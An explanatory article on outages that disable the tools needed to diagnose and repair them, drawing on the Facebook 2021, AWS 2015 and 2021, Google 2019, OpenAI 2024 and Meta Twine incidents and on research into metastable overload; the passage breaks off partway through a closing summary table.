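# Outages that disable the tools needed to diagnose and repair them

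## What does it mean for an outage to disable its own repair?

An outage is a period in which a service, such as a website, a cloud computing platform or a telephone network, stops working or works badly. Operators repair most outages through software. They watch the system with monitoring tools, sign in to the affected machines over a network and undo the change that caused the trouble. But the monitoring tools, the network and the sign-in system often run on the same equipment as the service under repair. When one fault disables both the service and these tools, the outage can continue for hours after engineers have understood it.

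OpenAI had an outage of this kind on December 11, 2024, when a new program for collecting measurements overloaded the software OpenAI uses to administer its machines. According to the timeline in OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), alerts reached engineers at 3:13 pm, and they had identified the cause by 3:16 pm, when the first customers were affected. To remove the new program, the engineers needed the administrative software it had overloaded, which they could not access. The last machines recovered at 7:38 pm, four hours and 22 minutes after the engineers had identified the cause.

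Lorin Hochstein's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (Surfing Complexity, 2024) quotes the computer scientist James Mickens, "I HAVE NO TOOLS BECAUSE I’VE DESTROYED MY TOOLS WITH MY TOOLS", and links the OpenAI incident to Facebook's outage of October 2021. In both outages, the failure that broke the production systems also broke the systems that operators needed for their own work.

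This observation predates both outages. SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* came out of a 2017 workshop where engineers and researchers compared three failures at companies that had little else in common. All three involved what the participants called "strange loops", in which part of a system depends on a function that it also provides. In one case, engineers needed log records (entries that programs write about their own activity) to understand why a log-processing program had slowed down. The slowdown kept new records from reaching the remote log, and each command the engineers typed to investigate produced more log traffic, which slowed the system further.

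Such a loop is also called a circular dependency, where repairing or starting A requires B, and B requires A. It does no harm during normal operation, so people can build one without noticing. It matters when it runs through the recovery path, which is everything operators need to notice a failure, find its cause, reach the faulty system and change it.

### The steps of a repair

To repair an outage, somebody has to notice the problem, diagnose it, coordinate the people working on it, get access to the faulty system, make the change, and confirm that it worked.

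Engineers can notice an outage very quickly. When Google's network in the eastern United States became congested in June 2019, they had an alert within two minutes (Google Cloud, 2019). But an alert rarely shows the cause. SNAFUcatchers found that engineers then search for it by forming a provisional idea of the fault, looking for evidence and revising the idea, sometimes over several rounds.

That search needs data, and on December 7, 2021, the operators of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, lost much of theirs. A surge of connections congested the equipment joining AWS's main network to an internal one that carries monitoring and other basic services, so live monitoring data stopped reaching the operations teams (AWS, 2021). The teams turned to logs, saw errors in the internal address-lookup system and focused on moving that system's traffic away from the congested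 paths. They finished by 9:28 am, about two hours into the event. Several services improved, but the congestion remained.

Coordination is easy to overlook because it normally takes almost no effort. Engineers often pursue several lines of investigation at once and keep one another informed mostly by chat. In one failure that SNAFUcatchers studied, the chat system itself went down during the response, and the participants switched to telephone calls.

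Access means having a working route to the faulty machine and the credentials to sign in. OpenAI's engineers lacked a working route in December 2024. In Facebook's 2021 outage, the routes disappeared entirely, so the company had to send people to its data centers.

Even with access, engineers need a way to make the change. AWS installs new software and settings through deployment systems. In December 2021 those systems ran on the congested internal network, so the congestion slowed the repair as well as the diagnosis. SNAFUcatchers described a firm that changed its website up to twenty times a day through an automated process. Routine maintenance on that process introduced a fault that could have blocked all further changes. The website was still running, but the staff considered this a more serious emergency than a website outage because they relied on the process to fix everything else.

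Engineers study the result of each intervention to learn whether they have understood the fault. At AWS, the monitoring data was still missing after the first fix, so the operators had less information for judging later fixes. They also moved slowly because many customers' applications were still running normally and they feared breaking them.

A repair needs every one of these steps, so speed at one cannot make up for a blockage at another. OpenAI's engineers went from alert to diagnosis in three minutes, so a perfect diagnostic tool would have shortened their outage of more than four hours by at most three minutes. A blockage at a later step can also delay an earlier one. At Facebook, the loss of access delayed the diagnosis, because engineers could confirm what had gone wrong only once they were inside the data centers and able to work on the machines.

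### Networks, addresses and control planes

A backbone is the network that connects an organization's computing sites. Facebook's consists of tens of thousands of miles of fiber-optic cable. It links large data centers, which store data and do the heavy computing, with small facilities that connect to the public internet. When someone opens a Facebook app, the request goes to the nearest small facility and then across the backbone to a data center. The answer comes back the same way.

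The domain name system (DNS) translates names, such as a website's, into the numerical addresses that computers use to reach one another. Companies also run DNS internally so that their own programs can find each other, and the address-lookup system that occupied AWS's operators in 2021 was an internal DNS. Losing DNS can therefore cut off an engineer's diagnostic tool as well as a customer's phone.

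Networks use BGP, the border gateway protocol, to announce to each other which addresses can be reached through them. If a network withdraws an announcement, the machines behind it may be working and still be unreachable. DNS depends on BGP because the servers that match names to addresses have addresses of their own, and the rest of the internet needs a route to those servers before it can look anything up.

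Engineers also divide large systems into a control plane and a data plane. The control plane configures, starts and stops resources, and the data plane does the everyday work, such as serving requests. During the AWS event of 2021, virtual machines that customers had already started kept running, but requests to start new ones failed more often than usual. AWS's public DNS service kept answering queries, but customers could not change their entries in it for seven hours. Some of the programs that customers ran in containers (self-contained software packages) also kept working, but if one stopped, nobody could restart it until the control plane recovered.

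Most repairs are changes, and changes usually go through the control plane. If the control plane fails, a system can therefore keep serving its users normally even though nobody can change it. How long that lasts depends on the design. Google designed its network to keep running for a while without a control plane, and in June 2019 it ran that way for several minutes before routes between some sites disappeared and capacity fell sharply.

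The software that locked out OpenAI's engineers was the control plane of Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines. Control planes can also hinder a repair without blocking it. In a separate incident, OpenAI engineers moved work off the affected groups of machines by hand, and an unresponsive control plane made this harder.

Out-of-band access lets engineers reach network equipment without using the network that the equipment provides, typically through a separate line into the maintenance port of a router, the device that directs traffic through a network. It is the obvious answer to a network failure that shuts out the network's own engineers, but it helps only if it does not depend on the network that failed. Facebook had out-of-band access in 2021, but it was down at the same time as the main network.

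### Four ways to share a fault

A common-cause failure occurs when one event disables several parts that engineers had assumed would fail independently. This can happen to a service and its recovery path in four ways.

Repair may depend directly on the part that failed. Many of the internal tools Facebook's engineers normally used to investigate outages needed DNS, so they stopped working when DNS failed.

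A repair tool may compete with the service for the same capacity. In June 2019, according to Google Cloud, several Google regions stopped using more than half of their available network capacity, and the engineers' debugging tools had to share the rest with all other traffic. This differs from a direct dependency because a congested network still carries some traffic, so engineers can free some capacity by cutting other traffic. Google's engineers lowered the priority of less critical traffic for this reason.

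The recovery path may also be adequate only for a smaller failure than the one that occurs. Facebook had long run "storm" drills in which it took a service, a data center or an entire region offline, but it had never simulated the loss of the whole backbone, which would cut off every data center at once. When the backbone did fail, experience from the drills still helped engineers bring services back without a second crash.

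Finally, operators may keep the keys or instructions for a repair inside the system that fails. Google's engineers had found the cause of the June 2019 outage by 1:01 pm, but they had to rebuild configuration data lost when the control plane stopped, and did not begin distributing it until 2:03 pm.

A single outage can involve more than one of these problems. OpenAI's engineers depended directly on the Kubernetes control plane, which they couldn't reach because it was overloaded. In Google's outage, network congestion hampered the debugging tools, and configuration data was lost. The distinction still matters because a remedy for one problem may not help with another. A saved copy of the configuration would have spared Google from rebuilding it, but would not have freed network capacity for the debugging tools.

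### Outages that are long for other reasons

Many outages last a long time without interfering with their own repair. A rough test for interference is whether the outage would have been much shorter if every tool, network and credential had kept working. OpenAI's December 2024 outage clearly would have been much shorter, because OpenAI describes reverting a bad change as generally straightforward.

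A Google outage in July 2019 almost certainly did not disable its own repair. Physical damage to bundles of optical fiber serving the company's us-east1 region, in the eastern United States, disrupted service from 10:25 am on July 2 until 7:35 the next morning (Google Cloud, 2019). The disruption lasted that long because the cable had to be mended. Engineers rerouted traffic in the meantime and restored the normal routing after the repair, so they evidently still had control of the network.

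Inexperience can also prolong an outage, and better access to the failed system does not remedy it. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes an outage in September 2012, when Google emailed thousands of employees that the WiFi password on its commuter buses had changed. The rush to look up the new password overwhelmed an internal password manager that Google had built years earlier for a small group of administrators. The password manager had not failed in five years, and the engineer on call had no experience of dealing with its failures.

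Real outages often mix these causes. In one case that SNAFUcatchers examined, the engineers immediately knew the source of the trouble but had difficulty finding a safe countermeasure, and a strange loop also complicated matters.

Microsoft's outage of November 12 and 13, 2026 is also hard to classify. It left corporate customers and government agencies around the world without email for about 24 hours. Microsoft (2026) traced its start to a hidden defect in Windows that made network gateway servers unresponsive under heavy load. Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft Declares “Code Red” After Disastrous Outage*, cited a Reuters report about internal memos. Engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages across 11 chats in Teams, Microsoft's messaging product, while the diagnostic data they needed was scattered across different tracking systems. Scattered data slows a diagnosis even when the outage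 doesn't affect the data, so that part of the delay looks like ordinary disorganization. But Microsoft listed Teams among the affected services, so the engineers were coordinating the repair through a product that the same fault had already impaired for some users, though their chats evidently kept working.

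## How did Facebook lose the means to repair its network in October 2021?

On October 4, 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp disappeared from the internet for nearly six hours. The outage began with a command that an engineer at their parent company, Facebook (now Meta), ran during routine maintenance. The engineer said at the start of the outage that the command might be responsible, according to *SREcon EMEA 2022* (2022), an attendee's notes on a conference where Meta gave a talk about the outage. So the company had a good lead on the cause, but its engineers couldn't reach the machines to check it or undo the damage.

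### How one command made Facebook unreachable

Facebook's engineers often take part of the backbone offline to repair a fiber line, add capacity or update a router's software. During one of these jobs on October 4, they issued a command to assess how much backbone capacity was available. Facebook explained the next day that the command had instead taken down every connection in the backbone and cut off all the data centers. Engineers "drain" a router by moving traffic off it before they work on it, which is harmless while other routers can take the traffic. The title of the talk described by Richard (2022), *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, indicates that all the routers were drained at once, which left none to take the traffic.

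Facebook had a tool to audit such commands, but a bug kept it from stopping this one. After Meta's talk, the audience asked why the company had let the tool "fail open", meaning that commands go through when the tool doesn't work properly. A tool that fails closed would block them, which is safer on an ordinary day but could also block an urgent repair.

The loss of the backbone then caused DNS to fail. Facebook kept its DNS servers in its small facilities. Each server checked whether it could reach the data centers and withdrew its BGP announcement if it couldn't. This makes sense when one facility loses its connection, because users' requests then go to a facility that still works. On October 4 every facility lost its connection at once, so all the DNS servers withdrew their announcements and became unreachable, although they were still running.

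Network operators disagreed about whether this design was sound. Ohta (2021), in *Facebook post-mortems*, called it bad engineering, because a company can protect its DNS by running several servers at different addresses, without withdrawing any routes. Ohta also thought that Facebook's internal tools should still have been able to reach the DNS servers, but most of them seem to have had no path to use, with the backbone down and the public routes gone.

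Another operator, Tom Beecher, pointed out that answers from the DNS servers would have been useless anyway, since they would have led to machines nobody could reach. Bjørn Mork replied that some of the engineers' tools might have been outside the data centers, or even outside Facebook's network. Slabbert (2021) agreed in *Better description of what happened* that this was the important question. If Mork was right, the health check made a large difference to the people trying to repair Facebook, though little to those trying to open it.

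### The outage as other networks saw it

Facebook's account gives no times, but other companies recorded them. Madory (2021), in *Facebook suffers global outage*, found that traffic to Facebook virtually disappeared at 15:39 UTC (11:39 am in New York). The best record of the following hours comes from Cloudflare, which runs a public DNS service. Martinho and Strickx, in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, report a burst of routing changes from Facebook at around 15:40.

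About ten minutes later, facebook.com stopped working on Cloudflare's service. At 15:51 Cloudflare's engineers opened an incident because they feared their own service was at fault. By 15:58 they had noticed that Facebook was no longer announcing routes to its DNS servers. Other networks still had routes to some other Facebook addresses, but these were of little use without DNS.

Other companies' DNS services normally keep copies of recent answers, which can hide a short failure. According to APNIC Labs' *Learning from Facebook's Mistakes*, Facebook had set the copies of its answers to expire quickly, so its names stopped resolving soon after its DNS servers became unreachable. Apps then kept retrying and people kept reloading pages. According to Martinho and Strickx, DNS services around the world received 30 times as many queries as usual.

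Cloudflare saw new routing activity from Facebook at around 21:00, about five hours and 20 minutes after the first routing changes, and facebook.com worked again at 21:20. Facebook's engineers spent almost all of the outage trying to reach the fault or repair it, and very little of it on the restart.

### Getting to the machines

With the backbone and DNS down, the engineers had lost their usual route into the data centers and many of their tools. Krebs on Security (2021) described the deadlock that evening, citing a source who had spoken with someone on the recovery effort. Most employees were working remotely, and the faulty change blocked them from reversing it. Employees in Facebook's buildings were no better off, because the internal tools used the company's own domain names, which had stopped working. This second-hand account fits the one Facebook published the next day.

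Facebook had made its data centers hard to enter and the routers inside hard to modify, even for someone who got in. The engineers it sent there needed extra time to activate the secure procedures that would let them work on the machines, though Facebook has not said how much.

The press reported more about this stage than the company did. According to an internal memo cited in a *New York Times* article by Mike Isaac and Sheera Frenkel, reprinted in the NZ Herald, a small team was on its way to the data center in Santa Clara, California, to try a "manual reset" of the servers. A later version of the article, published in San Jose Inside as *Gone in minutes, out for hours*, cited three unnamed people familiar with the matter who said that service returned after a team got access to the servers there. Facebook's account mentions several data centers without naming them, so Santa Clara may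 have been only one of the sites where engineers worked.

### Why the out-of-band access failed

The failure of Facebook's out-of-band access puzzled many network engineers, and in its account the company said only that it was down. Sinn, in *How to Not Cut Off The Branch You're Sitting On*, took this to mean that the out-of-band network was already down when the maintenance began, but Facebook's wording could equally mean that the outage caused the network to fail.

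Engineers discussed the problem on the North American Network Operators' Group mailing list. Nussbacher (2021) argued that out-of-band access should not need announced routes, because it usually runs through a modem on a local telephone or wireless line. After Facebook published its account, Nussbacher (2021), in *Facebook post-mortems*, asked whether the company was acknowledging that the loss of DNS had broken its out-of-band access.

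Slabbert named two ways this could have happened. Engineers might have needed DNS to look up the addresses of important devices, or the system that checked their credentials might have needed it. A printed list of addresses would solve the lookup problem but would not help anyone sign in. Maimon (2021), in *Facebook post-mortems*, thought the lookup problem was realistic enough, and asked who remembers the names of machines on an out-of-band network.

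According to the attendee's notes on Meta's 2022 talk, the out-of-band access depended on certain domains being online, and those domains disappeared along with the DNS servers. Nussbacher's suspicion was therefore right, at least in outline. Engineers needed the out-of-band access to restore the backbone remotely, but that access needed DNS, and the DNS servers would not announce their routes again until they could reach the data centers over the backbone. Someone had to go to the machines to break this circular dependency.

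Sinn suggests a different weakness, which is that companies often build such networks from leftover equipment and pay little attention to whether they work. That may well be true in general, but the notes on Meta's talk point to a wrong design assumption, which could have survived even in a well-maintained network. Mauch (2021), in *Disaster Recovery Process*, observed that most out-of-band systems now run over the internet. An engineer can easily think a connection like this is separate from the company's network and overlook that it still uses the company's domain names.

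The notes do not specify which domains the access needed or whether engineers needed them for lookup or for signing in. Facebook's account also doesn't identify the maintenance command or describe the bug in the audit tool. A spokesperson asked about the tool for Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?* replied that the company had nothing to add. Santosh Janardhan, the head of infrastructure who wrote Facebook's account, gave a public talk about the outage in August 2022, listed in the program of @Scale (2022). Meta spoke about it again that October, but the attendee at that talk felt that it still didn't explain well why the routers had drained incorrectly.

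### Doors and messages

The best-known story about the outage is that Facebook's employees could not enter their own buildings. It began with a tweet by Frenkel, which SFist's *Facebook employee ID badges weren't even working so they couldn't get in* (2021) reproduced. Someone at Facebook had told Frenkel that employees could not get in to assess the outage because their badges didn't work. SFist also mentioned message board posts by people who claimed to work at Facebook and said their badges were fine. The *Times* article then reported that some employees could not enter buildings and conference rooms, and that security engineers could not get to server areas.

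Facebook's account doesn't mention badges. Kumari (2021), in *Disaster Recovery Process*, doubted that badges had affected the repair, because an employee locked out of an office is not the same as an engineer locked out of a data center. Kumari added that important buildings have security staff with physical keys or special cards.

This objection was reasonable at the time, but the notes on Meta's talk weaken it. According to the notes, access control at the data centers failed too, because it could not reach the central network. So the doors probably hindered the repair, though the delay may have been short if guards could let people in.

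Nearly all the evidence about staff communications comes from the press. Employees told the *Times* that they had trouble making calls on work phones and receiving email from outside the company, and that Workplace, its internal communications platform, was down. Some switched to Zoom, LinkedIn or Discord. An internal memo that the *Times* saw listed the calendar and security systems among the tools affected. APNIC Labs quotes an employee who told NBC News that even tools from other companies were out of reach.

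Facebook itself confirmed only the general point that the outage had hit many internal tools and made diagnosis and repair harder, which it said in its first statement. There is no good evidence of how much the loss of chat and email slowed the people doing the repair.

### Bringing the services back

After the engineers restored the backbone, letting all users return at once was still risky. Power use at individual data centers had fallen by tens of megawatts while the machines were idle, and a sudden jump could have endangered the electrical equipment. The surge of requests could also have crashed the services again.

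The caches made this more likely. A cache keeps copies of data that users often request, so that slower systems behind it don't have to supply the data each time. According to the attendee's notes, Facebook's caches had started to go "cold" during the long outage, meaning they no longer held enough useful copies. The systems behind them therefore had more work than usual when users returned.

Facebook increased the load gradually. During the restart, it used emergency switches that reduce the load across its systems, which it had added during the COVID-19 pandemic and which proved unexpectedly useful.

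The company's "storm" drills also helped with the restart, but they were much less help with the lockout because none had covered the loss of the whole backbone. When engineers take one region offline in a drill, they can presumably still work from the rest of the network. Beecher guessed that Facebook had considered the loss of every data center too unlikely to plan for. The notes on Meta's talk support this guess. According to them, the company had never anticipated losing all access to all its data centers.

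### Was the slower recovery worth it?

In Facebook's account of the outage, Janardhan acknowledged that the company's protections against unauthorized access had slowed the recovery, but judged that much better day-to-day security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event.

There is a good case for accepting slower repairs in exchange for security. Facebook has to keep intruders away from its equipment all the time, and a router that is hard to modify protects the network even from someone who has got into the building. Communications of the ACM cites an estimate that the outage cost the company about $60 million. If the secure procedures added one hour, they accounted for roughly $10 million of that loss, and a serious break-in could plausibly cost much more. But Facebook published neither the length of the delay nor any estimate of the attacks its protections prevent, so outsiders cannot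 properly check this comparison.

The calculation also leaves out everyone else's losses. Madory, in *Facebook’s historic outage, explained*, multiplied the company's claimed 3.5 billion users by the length of the outage to get about 1.2 trillion person-minutes of lost service. That figure exaggerates the harm, because few people would have used the apps throughout the outage, but some users depended on them heavily. Samir Munir, who ran a food-delivery business in Delhi, took orders through WhatsApp and could not reach any customers. Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* lists healthcare workers and organizations that provide lifesaving services among those whose work was disrupted. Facebook made a choice about security partly on behalf of the people who relied on it, and APNIC Labs asked whether Facebook's users, advertisers and shareholders would have accepted the same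 risk.

The trade-off also explains only part of the delay. Janardhan's argument supports strong locks and tamper-resistant routers, but it doesn't explain why the out-of-band access relied on domains that could disappear with the main network. The trade-off partly explains the door system, because a company needs some central control over badges to revoke them when people leave, as Kumari noted. But Jeff Shultz, another operator on the mailing list, suggested that the doors could fall back on something in the local network when the outside connection fails. That would keep most of the security without the same risk of a lockout.

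Slow recovery can also be a security problem. Johnny Young, a former IBM cybersecurity expert, told Communications of the ACM that Facebook's explanation implied that a hacker inside the network could take all of it down with a single command. Young relied on Facebook's short public account, and the company may have had defenses it didn't describe. But if Young was right, such an attacker would also have benefited from every obstacle that slowed the repair. Facebook was probably right to make its routers hard to tamper with, but that doesn't justify the other dependencies that locked its engineers out.

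### A smaller lockout at Meta

Meta now has software that tracks dependencies among its systems and checks for any that would prevent a recovery, but some have still got through. *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes a later incident in Twine, the control plane that starts and stops programs on Meta's machines. Twine needs data stores to keep track of its work. Meta's design called for a separate, higher-level scheduler to run these stores, but one had ended up under the control of the ordinary scheduler, which could not work without it.

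The loop did no harm until Meta installed a faulty version of the scheduler, which began stopping programs that should have kept running, including the data store. The scheduler then failed too, and engineers could not reverse the change in the normal way because that required the scheduler.

This time the engineers could use Belljar, Meta's set of emergency tools for starting basic programs when no scheduler is working. They used it to run a temporary copy of the scheduler with the faulty part turned off. The scheduler recovered and restarted the programs it had stopped, and the engineers could then reverse the original change as usual.

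Most users noticed only a short outage. Meta had been installing the new version in stages, so the fault affected a single data center, and engineers could send users' traffic to others. @Scale, the website of an engineering conference that Meta's staff contribute to, dates what appears to be the same incident to March 2025. Meta later moved the data store to a scheduler that did not depend on it, and required the team to practice regularly with Belljar.

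## How can overload keep engineers from removing the overload?

Engineers facing an overload still have a route to their machines, unlike Facebook's engineers, but so much other traffic fills it that their commands arrive late or fail. The crowded part may be a network link, as when faulty data packets flooded the telephone company CenturyLink's network in 2018, or a control service that handles both everyday requests and the commands for repairing it.

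A failure at AWS on September 20, 2015 is a small-scale example of this mechanism. DynamoDB, an AWS database service, keeps customers' data on many storage servers, and an internal metadata service tracks which server holds which data. Each storage server regularly requests the current list of the data it holds from the metadata service. If the list takes too long to arrive, the storage server stops accepting customers' requests and tries again. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts*, the lists had grown over several months as customers adopted a new indexing feature, and some now took almost all the permitted time to process.

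At 2:19 am, a brief network disruption caused many storage servers to request their lists from the metadata service at once. The service slowed down and didn't respond before the deadline, so the servers sent their requests again. Servers that the disruption hadn't affected then failed their routine checks and began requesting their lists too. By 2:37 am, about 55% of customers' requests were failing.

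The engineers tried to add capacity to the metadata service, but this required sending it administrative requests, which it was too busy to handle. At 5:06 am, after several failed attempts, they decided to pause the other requests to the service. The retries decreased, the administrative requests went through, and the engineers added the capacity. Most customers could use DynamoDB normally again by 7:10 am.

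The overload continued for hours after the network disruption that started it, and it also blocked the obvious repair. Either problem can happen without the other, and they need different remedies.

### Why an overload can outlast its cause

Most programs resend a request if they get no answer. These retries hide brief faults from users, but if a long queue is causing the delay, the retries make the queue longer.

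In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated a server that can process 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. Clients resend a request if they have waited four steps for an answer. After a small surge, the server clears the backlog with its spare capacity and returns to normal. After a large one, it never catches up, even though clients have gone back to making 30 new requests per step.

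The tipping point is a queue of about 140 requests, which takes the server four steps to process at 35 requests per step. Once the queue is longer than that, clients send each request at least twice before they get an answer, so about 60 requests arrive in each step, more than the server can process. Much of the server's work is then wasted on retries of requests it has already answered.

Retries also multiply when one service calls another. Uber's *How Uber Protects Against Retry Storms* (2026) gives the example of a chain in which every service tries a failed call twice. If the failing service is three calls deep, it receives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times its normal traffic. If each service may retry only 10% of its requests, the failing service receives 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1, or about 1.33 times its normal traffic. Uber's engineers also let only the service directly above the failure retry, which limits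 the increase to 10%.

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the name "metastable failure" for overloads that sustain themselves in this way. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) developed the definition. A trigger first pushes the load above the system's capacity, either by adding load or by removing capacity. A feedback loop, which the paper calls the sustaining effect, then keeps it there after the trigger has gone. Retries are one such loop. Another occurs when a busy program has to spend more time clearing out memory, which leaves less time for the work that is filling it.

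Huang and colleagues also worked out the highest load at which a system is safe from metastable failure. It is the normal capacity divided by the largest factor by which the feedback can multiply the load, and then by the largest factor by which it can shrink the capacity. Suppose a service can process 900 requests per second and clients may retry each request twice. The load can triple, so the service is safe up to 300 requests per second. If overload can also halve its capacity, the limit is 150, and if clients may retry without limit, no load is safe.

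Few companies want to leave most of their machines idle, so they accept some risk. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests per second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the company can serve 3,000 per second, but if the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database. The database then times out, so nothing refills the cache. One database cluster in their survey ran at only 10% to 30% of capacity, and it recovered by itself as soon as the trigger was gone.

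Huang and colleagues surveyed hundreds of public incident reports and found 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations. Retries sustained more than half of these failures, and engineers most often ended them by reducing the load. The finding about load reduction is weaker than it looks, because the researchers used load reduction as one of the signs of a metastable failure. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes such failures as rare overall but surprisingly common among widely reported cloud outages.

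Farahbakhsh and colleagues object that this approach starts from the symptom. In their view, the underlying fault is that several components each try to stabilize themselves and end up destabilizing one another. Overload is one result, but they also studied a gaming platform where the number of active servers kept rising and falling. Their theory leads to different remedies. In the simulation, clients that wait longer after each failed attempt never cause a permanent overload. A server that handles new requests before retries can also avoid one without the extra waiting.

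The same reasoning suggests that a server should handle engineers' commands before anything else. That would help with the other half of the DynamoDB problem, which the definition of metastable failure doesn't cover. Huang and colleagues briefly mention that fixing a trigger can depend on the system that the trigger has slowed down. This dependence was a large part of the problem in the outages at AWS, Google and OpenAI described below.

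### Amazon Web Services, December 7, 2021

AWS runs its customers' applications and most of its own services on a main network. It runs the services that the others rely on, including monitoring, internal DNS, authorization and parts of the control plane of EC2, which rents out virtual servers, on a separate internal network. Presumably the separation protects these services from problems among customers. But services on the two networks constantly depend on each other, and the traffic between them goes through devices that route it and translate addresses. Because so much depended on these devices, AWS had put them in several locations and given them ample capacity.

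At 7:30 am Pacific time, an automated process began adding capacity to a service on the main network. This unexpectedly caused many programs on the internal network to open more connections than the devices could handle. Delays and errors led to more connection attempts, so the congestion persisted. The programs should have waited longer between attempts. AWS had tested that behavior well, but a hidden fault in code that had run for many years kept it from working properly.

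The operators had no live monitoring data and spent the first two hours moving internal DNS traffic to other paths, but the devices stayed congested. With live data, they might have started with the largest sources of traffic, which they identified only later. But it was reasonable to start with DNS because every service depended on it and the operators believed its traffic was adding to the congestion.

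AWS blamed the slow progress after that on the missing monitoring data, the impaired deployment systems and the operators' care not to break customers' working applications. This caution would have slowed the work even with perfect tools, although operators probably need less caution when they can see the effect of a change.

The operators moved the heaviest traffic to dedicated devices, turned off some services that used the network heavily and added equipment. At 12:35 pm they halted deliveries for two hours from EventBridge, which passes messages between customers' programs. Congestion had eased considerably by 1:34 pm, and all the devices had recovered by 2:22 pm, six hours and 52 minutes after the surge. AWS hasn't said how much each measure contributed.

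Customers' running servers survived because they were on the main network and needed nothing new from the internal one. Engineers call this ability to keep running through a failure static stability, and it helps only as long as nothing needs to change. Customers had trouble launching new servers because the EC2 control plane, which sets them up, used services on the internal network. Launch errors began at 7:33 am and continued until 2:40 pm, 18 minutes after the devices recovered.

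Many of the servers that run API Gateway, which passes outside requests to customers' programs, lost contact with the internal network and had to be replaced. AWS normally does this automatically, but it could not do so until the EC2 control plane began to recover. API Gateway therefore took until 4:37 pm to mostly recover, more than two hours longer than the network.

### Google Cloud, June 2, 2019

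In Google's outage, traffic stayed roughly normal but the network's capacity shrank. Google divides the machines at each location into clusters, each with its own management software. It spreads the network's control plane over several clusters so that no single failure can stop it. During maintenance, such as work on power equipment, automation moves or stops the programs on the affected machines.

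According to Google Cloud, two settings and a bug caused this arrangement to fail. One setting allowed the automation to stop the network control programs during maintenance, and the other made their clusters eligible for a rare type of maintenance. Both settings were normally harmless, but the bug let the automation stop several independent clusters at once, even in different places. At 11:45 am Pacific time, maintenance began at one location and stopped the network control programs at several.

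Within minutes the network had withdrawn routes between some of those locations, and the traffic crowded onto the remaining links. Google's systems dropped large, less urgent transfers first to protect traffic that could not wait. As a result, Google Search users noticed little, but YouTube, Google Cloud customers and the engineers' own debugging tools still had to compete for the remaining capacity.

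Google published two accounts that differ on how hard the diagnosis was. Treynor Sloss (2019), in *An update on Sunday's service disruption*, wrote the next day that engineers had quickly identified the cause of the congestion, but the congestion then slowed their work on the configuration. In its fuller report three days later, Google Cloud wrote that the congestion had also significantly hampered debugging, and that engineers found the root cause at 1:01 pm, 76 minutes after the start. Both accounts may be right, because it is much easier to see that capacity has disappeared than to find out what removed it.

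Google had plans for working without its usual tools. Engineers lowered the priority of less important traffic and traveled to secure facilities designed to survive catastrophic failures. These plans worked, but carrying them out took some of those 76 minutes.

Once the engineers knew the cause, they stopped the maintenance automation, but this did not relieve the congestion because the control programs were still down and their configuration was lost. Rebuilding the configuration took 62 minutes, until 2:03 pm. Capacity began to return 76 minutes later, and full service returned 51 minutes after that, at 4:10 pm. The outage lasted four hours and 25 minutes.

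A safeguard also delayed recovery in three regions. The control plane for VPN gateways, which provide encrypted connections into Google's cloud, had entered a protective state that guards against incorrect changes. Engineers had to take it out of that state, and the gateways in those regions came back at 4:30 pm.

Google promised to store the network configuration so that nobody would have to rebuild it, and expected this to make recovery about ten times faster. It also promised to let the network run longer without its control plane and to test its emergency tools against this kind of failure.

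### OpenAI, December 11, 2024

OpenAI's outage began when the company installed a telemetry service, which collects measurements, on each of its hundreds of Kubernetes clusters. Each cluster is a group of machines, or nodes, with its own control plane. Engineers wanted better measurements of the control planes to make the company's systems more reliable.

The service's configuration made every node send demanding queries to the API servers, the part of the control plane that receives requests and commands. Each query also took more work to answer in a larger cluster. If that work grew in proportion to the number of nodes, a cluster with ten times as many nodes would produce about a hundred times the load, because it would send ten times as many queries and each would take ten times as much work. This growth in load explains why a test on a smaller cluster the day before had found no problem.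 OpenAI's engineers had checked how much processing power and memory the new service would use, but not how much work it would give the API servers.

Cached DNS answers then hid the damage for up to 20 minutes. Programs in a cluster used DNS to find one another, and DNS needed the control plane, but each node kept copies of recent answers, so the programs kept working after the control plane failed. Deployment began at 2:51 pm Pacific time. The engineers knew the cause by 3:16 pm, but by 3:20 pm the change was on every cluster. As the stored answers expired, the nodes sent their lookups to the DNS servers, which put more load on the control plane. The outage was at its worst at 3:40 pm.

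The engineer who blogs at ahmet.im found the speed of this deployment both impressive and concerning, and wrote that it is more usual to change one region at a time and wait 30 to 60 minutes before the next. The stored DNS answers would have expired during such a wait, so the first clusters would probably have failed visibly while the rest were still healthy.

The command to remove the telemetry service had to go through the overloaded API servers, so the engineers tried three ways of getting it through simultaneously. They made the clusters smaller, which reduced the load, and gave the API servers more resources. They also blocked network access to the administrative interface, which kept new queries out while the API servers recovered.

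From 3:27 pm, other engineers moved customers' traffic away from the affected clusters. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 pm, 80 minutes after the diagnosis, and the last at 7:38 pm. OpenAI credits the three efforts together and hasn't said which helped most. Clusters began to recover as soon as engineers regained access to their control planes, so the telemetry service was probably sustaining most of the overload. But in some clusters, many programs then tried to download what they needed at the same time, and engineers had to intervene again.

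OpenAI admitted that it had no way to guarantee access to the API servers under such pressure, and promised to build break-glass access, an emergency route that engineers could use in any circumstances. It also promised to:

- deploy infrastructure changes in stages and monitor the control plane as well as the services;
- test what happens when the control plane disappears, and deliberately install bad changes to see whether its systems catch them;
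- end the services' dependence on the control plane for finding one another;
- limit the rush of downloads when clusters start, and practice replacing a whole cluster quickly.

### What broke each loop

| Outage | What repair shared with other traffic | What kept it full | What freed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, 2021 | The devices between the internal and main networks | New connections and retries | Moving or stopping traffic and adding equipment |
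| Google, 2019 | The remaining links between regions | Ordinary traffic on a smaller network | Rebuilding the configuration and restarting the control plane |
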